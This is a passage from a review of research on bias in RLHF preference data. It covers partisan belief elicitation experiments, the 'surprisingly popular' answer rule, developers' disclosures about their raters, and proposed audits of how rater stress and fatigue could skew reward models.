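Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, took the last idea further by using people's guesses about others as the labels. They recruited 810 Democrats and 780 Republicans for two experiments. In the larger one, 1,260 people read statements on controversial topics, such as "More guns equals less crime", and rated from 0 to 1 how far each counted as an argument under a given definition. They then gave a range for what they thought was the average rating of about 1,000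 other participants, half from each party. Half of the 1,260 could earn a bonus for narrow, accurate ranges, but the bonus made no notable difference.

The table shows the median ratings for four of the statements, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Statements | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of Democrats | Own judgment | 78 | 63 | 15 |
| Typical of Democrats | Guess about others | 56 | 54 | 2 |
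| Typical of Republicans | Own judgment | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| Typical of Republicans | Guess about others | 50 | 51 | 1 |

In the second experiment, 330 people guessed each party's average separately, and the researchers took the midpoint of the two guesses. The gap fell from 5 points to 1 for the Democratic statements and from 10 to 1 for the Republican ones.

But a smaller gap between the parties doesn't mean less skew. For the Democratic statements in the larger experiment, people's own judgments averaged about 67, while their guesses about others averaged about 58. Members of both parties thought Republicans would reject these statements more than Republicans actually did. The new question therefore removed most of the disagreement between the parties but added a shared error of about 10 points. For the Republican statements, people exaggerated both parties' leanings, and the errors largely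 cancelled out.

The researchers also found that guesses came closer than judgments to the average of the whole sample only when fewer than 19 people rated each statement. People's own judgments varied a lot, but averaging more of them reduces that noise, to about 7 points with 19 raters. Adding raters doesn't reduce the error that the guesses share. When all the raters came from one party, guesses remained better with up to about 40 raters. Preference datasets usually have far fewer than 19 ratings per item, so asking raters for guesses could help.

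However, Jakobsen and colleagues chose statements that had already divided the parties, asked whether something was an argument rather than whether it was good or harmful, and didn't train a model on the results. The method works only if developers know which groups matter and can describe them to raters. And if the aim is to learn what raters themselves value, as Ghafouri and colleagues want, asking them about others discards that information. For example, a refugee might be certain that an answer is dangerous but correctly predict that most people will call it harmless.

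### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues ask everyone for an answer and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. They then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% answer "yes" when asked if it is, and people predict on average that 75% will. "No" is more common than predicted, so the rule selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also expect most others to get it wrong, whereas those who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

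Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence. They also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. To show this, they constructed two questions with the same votes and confidence but opposite right answers.

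Their own rule depends on there being a right answer. The proof compares the actual world, where 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital, with one where it really is the capital and more people say so, perhaps 90%. People don't know which world they are in, so their predictions of that share fall between 60% and 90%. The true answer is therefore always more popular than predicted.

If two answers about immigration differ only in values, there may be no such fact to make one more popular, but the rule would still pick a winner. If 55% of raters prefer A but people predict that 65% will, the rule selects B only because people underestimated its support. The party experiments suggest that people often misjudge what their opponents think, so the winner could depend on which side people misjudge more.

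Prelec and colleagues claim the rule also works more widely, including for disputes over artistic merit, history and law. That is reasonable where people have evidence about which answer is best. Someone who believes in moral facts could extend the rule to values, but would have to assume that raters' moral opinions are evidence of those facts, just as votes are evidence about Harrisburg. On controversial topics, people could also manipulate the result by predicting low support for the answer they want to win, and raters with strong convictions would have the most reason to try. The researchers suggest paying people according to a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

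### What developers disclose about raters

Outsiders can rarely check any of these choices. Chalkidis searched the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for answers to ten questions about how the companies choose values and collect data. The most detailed information came from papers from 2022 and 2023, and later documents contained little or no information about who the raters were.

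| Developer | What it disclosed about raters |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | About 40 contractors, 53% from Southeast Asia and 17% from the US; 75% under 35; about 90% with a degree |
| Anthropic, 2022 | All based in the US; 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or younger; more than 70% with a degree |
| Meta, 2023 | Tests of writing, understanding of guidelines and handling of sensitive topics, but no demographics |
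| Google, from 2023 | Considered diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects |
| Alibaba | Nothing on hiring or training |

As Chalkidis summarises them, even the fullest disclosures don't cover raters' politics or how strongly they hold their views. Meta tested the people who wrote example answers, but it isn't clear whether those who compared answers took the tests too. Google didn't specify whether its diversity criteria applied to preference data.

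Chalkidis thinks the decline has less to do with secrecy than with three other factors: developers have shifted their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, may have little new to report about how they collect human feedback, and increasingly train on data written by models. The survey ends in 2025, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 follows the same pattern, describing the workers' tasks but not their backgrounds.

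Developers could disclose more about their raters without identifying anyone, including the rules and cutoffs for selecting them, the share of applicants who failed, and the pool's overall breakdown by politics and strength of conviction. To protect privacy, Trager and colleagues share their coders' politics and moral values only with researchers who ask. They had only five coders, and anonymity is harder to guarantee in a group that small than in a pool of hundreds.

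### Auditing the state raters are in

Even a balanced pool of raters could produce skewed data if working conditions affect everyone's judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, may prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If this affects 20% of ratings and raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model learns to score that answer about 0.12 higher.

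Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift. Agreement checks wouldn't detect it, because raters who share a shift still agree with each other. Testing the reward model on more ratings from the same pool wouldn't detect it either. The same is true of a conviction that most of a pool shares.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk want developers to check whether preferences drift during a session, after a run of distressing prompts, or when guidelines change. To do this, developers would need to record who made each rating and when, what that person had read beforehand, and how long they had worked without a break. These records could also help distinguish conviction from fatigue. A lasting moral view should affect the first rating of the day as much as the last, whereas the effect of stress or tiredness should grow over a session.

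No direct evidence yet shows that stress has shifted any preference data. The researchers draw mainly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators, and their figures of 20% and 15 points are illustrations. They also propose that outsiders test a model with 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly its answers validate the user's feelings. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model whose new preference ratings came from GPT-4o, so the pilot can show whether the measurements work but not whether human raters' stress affects a model.
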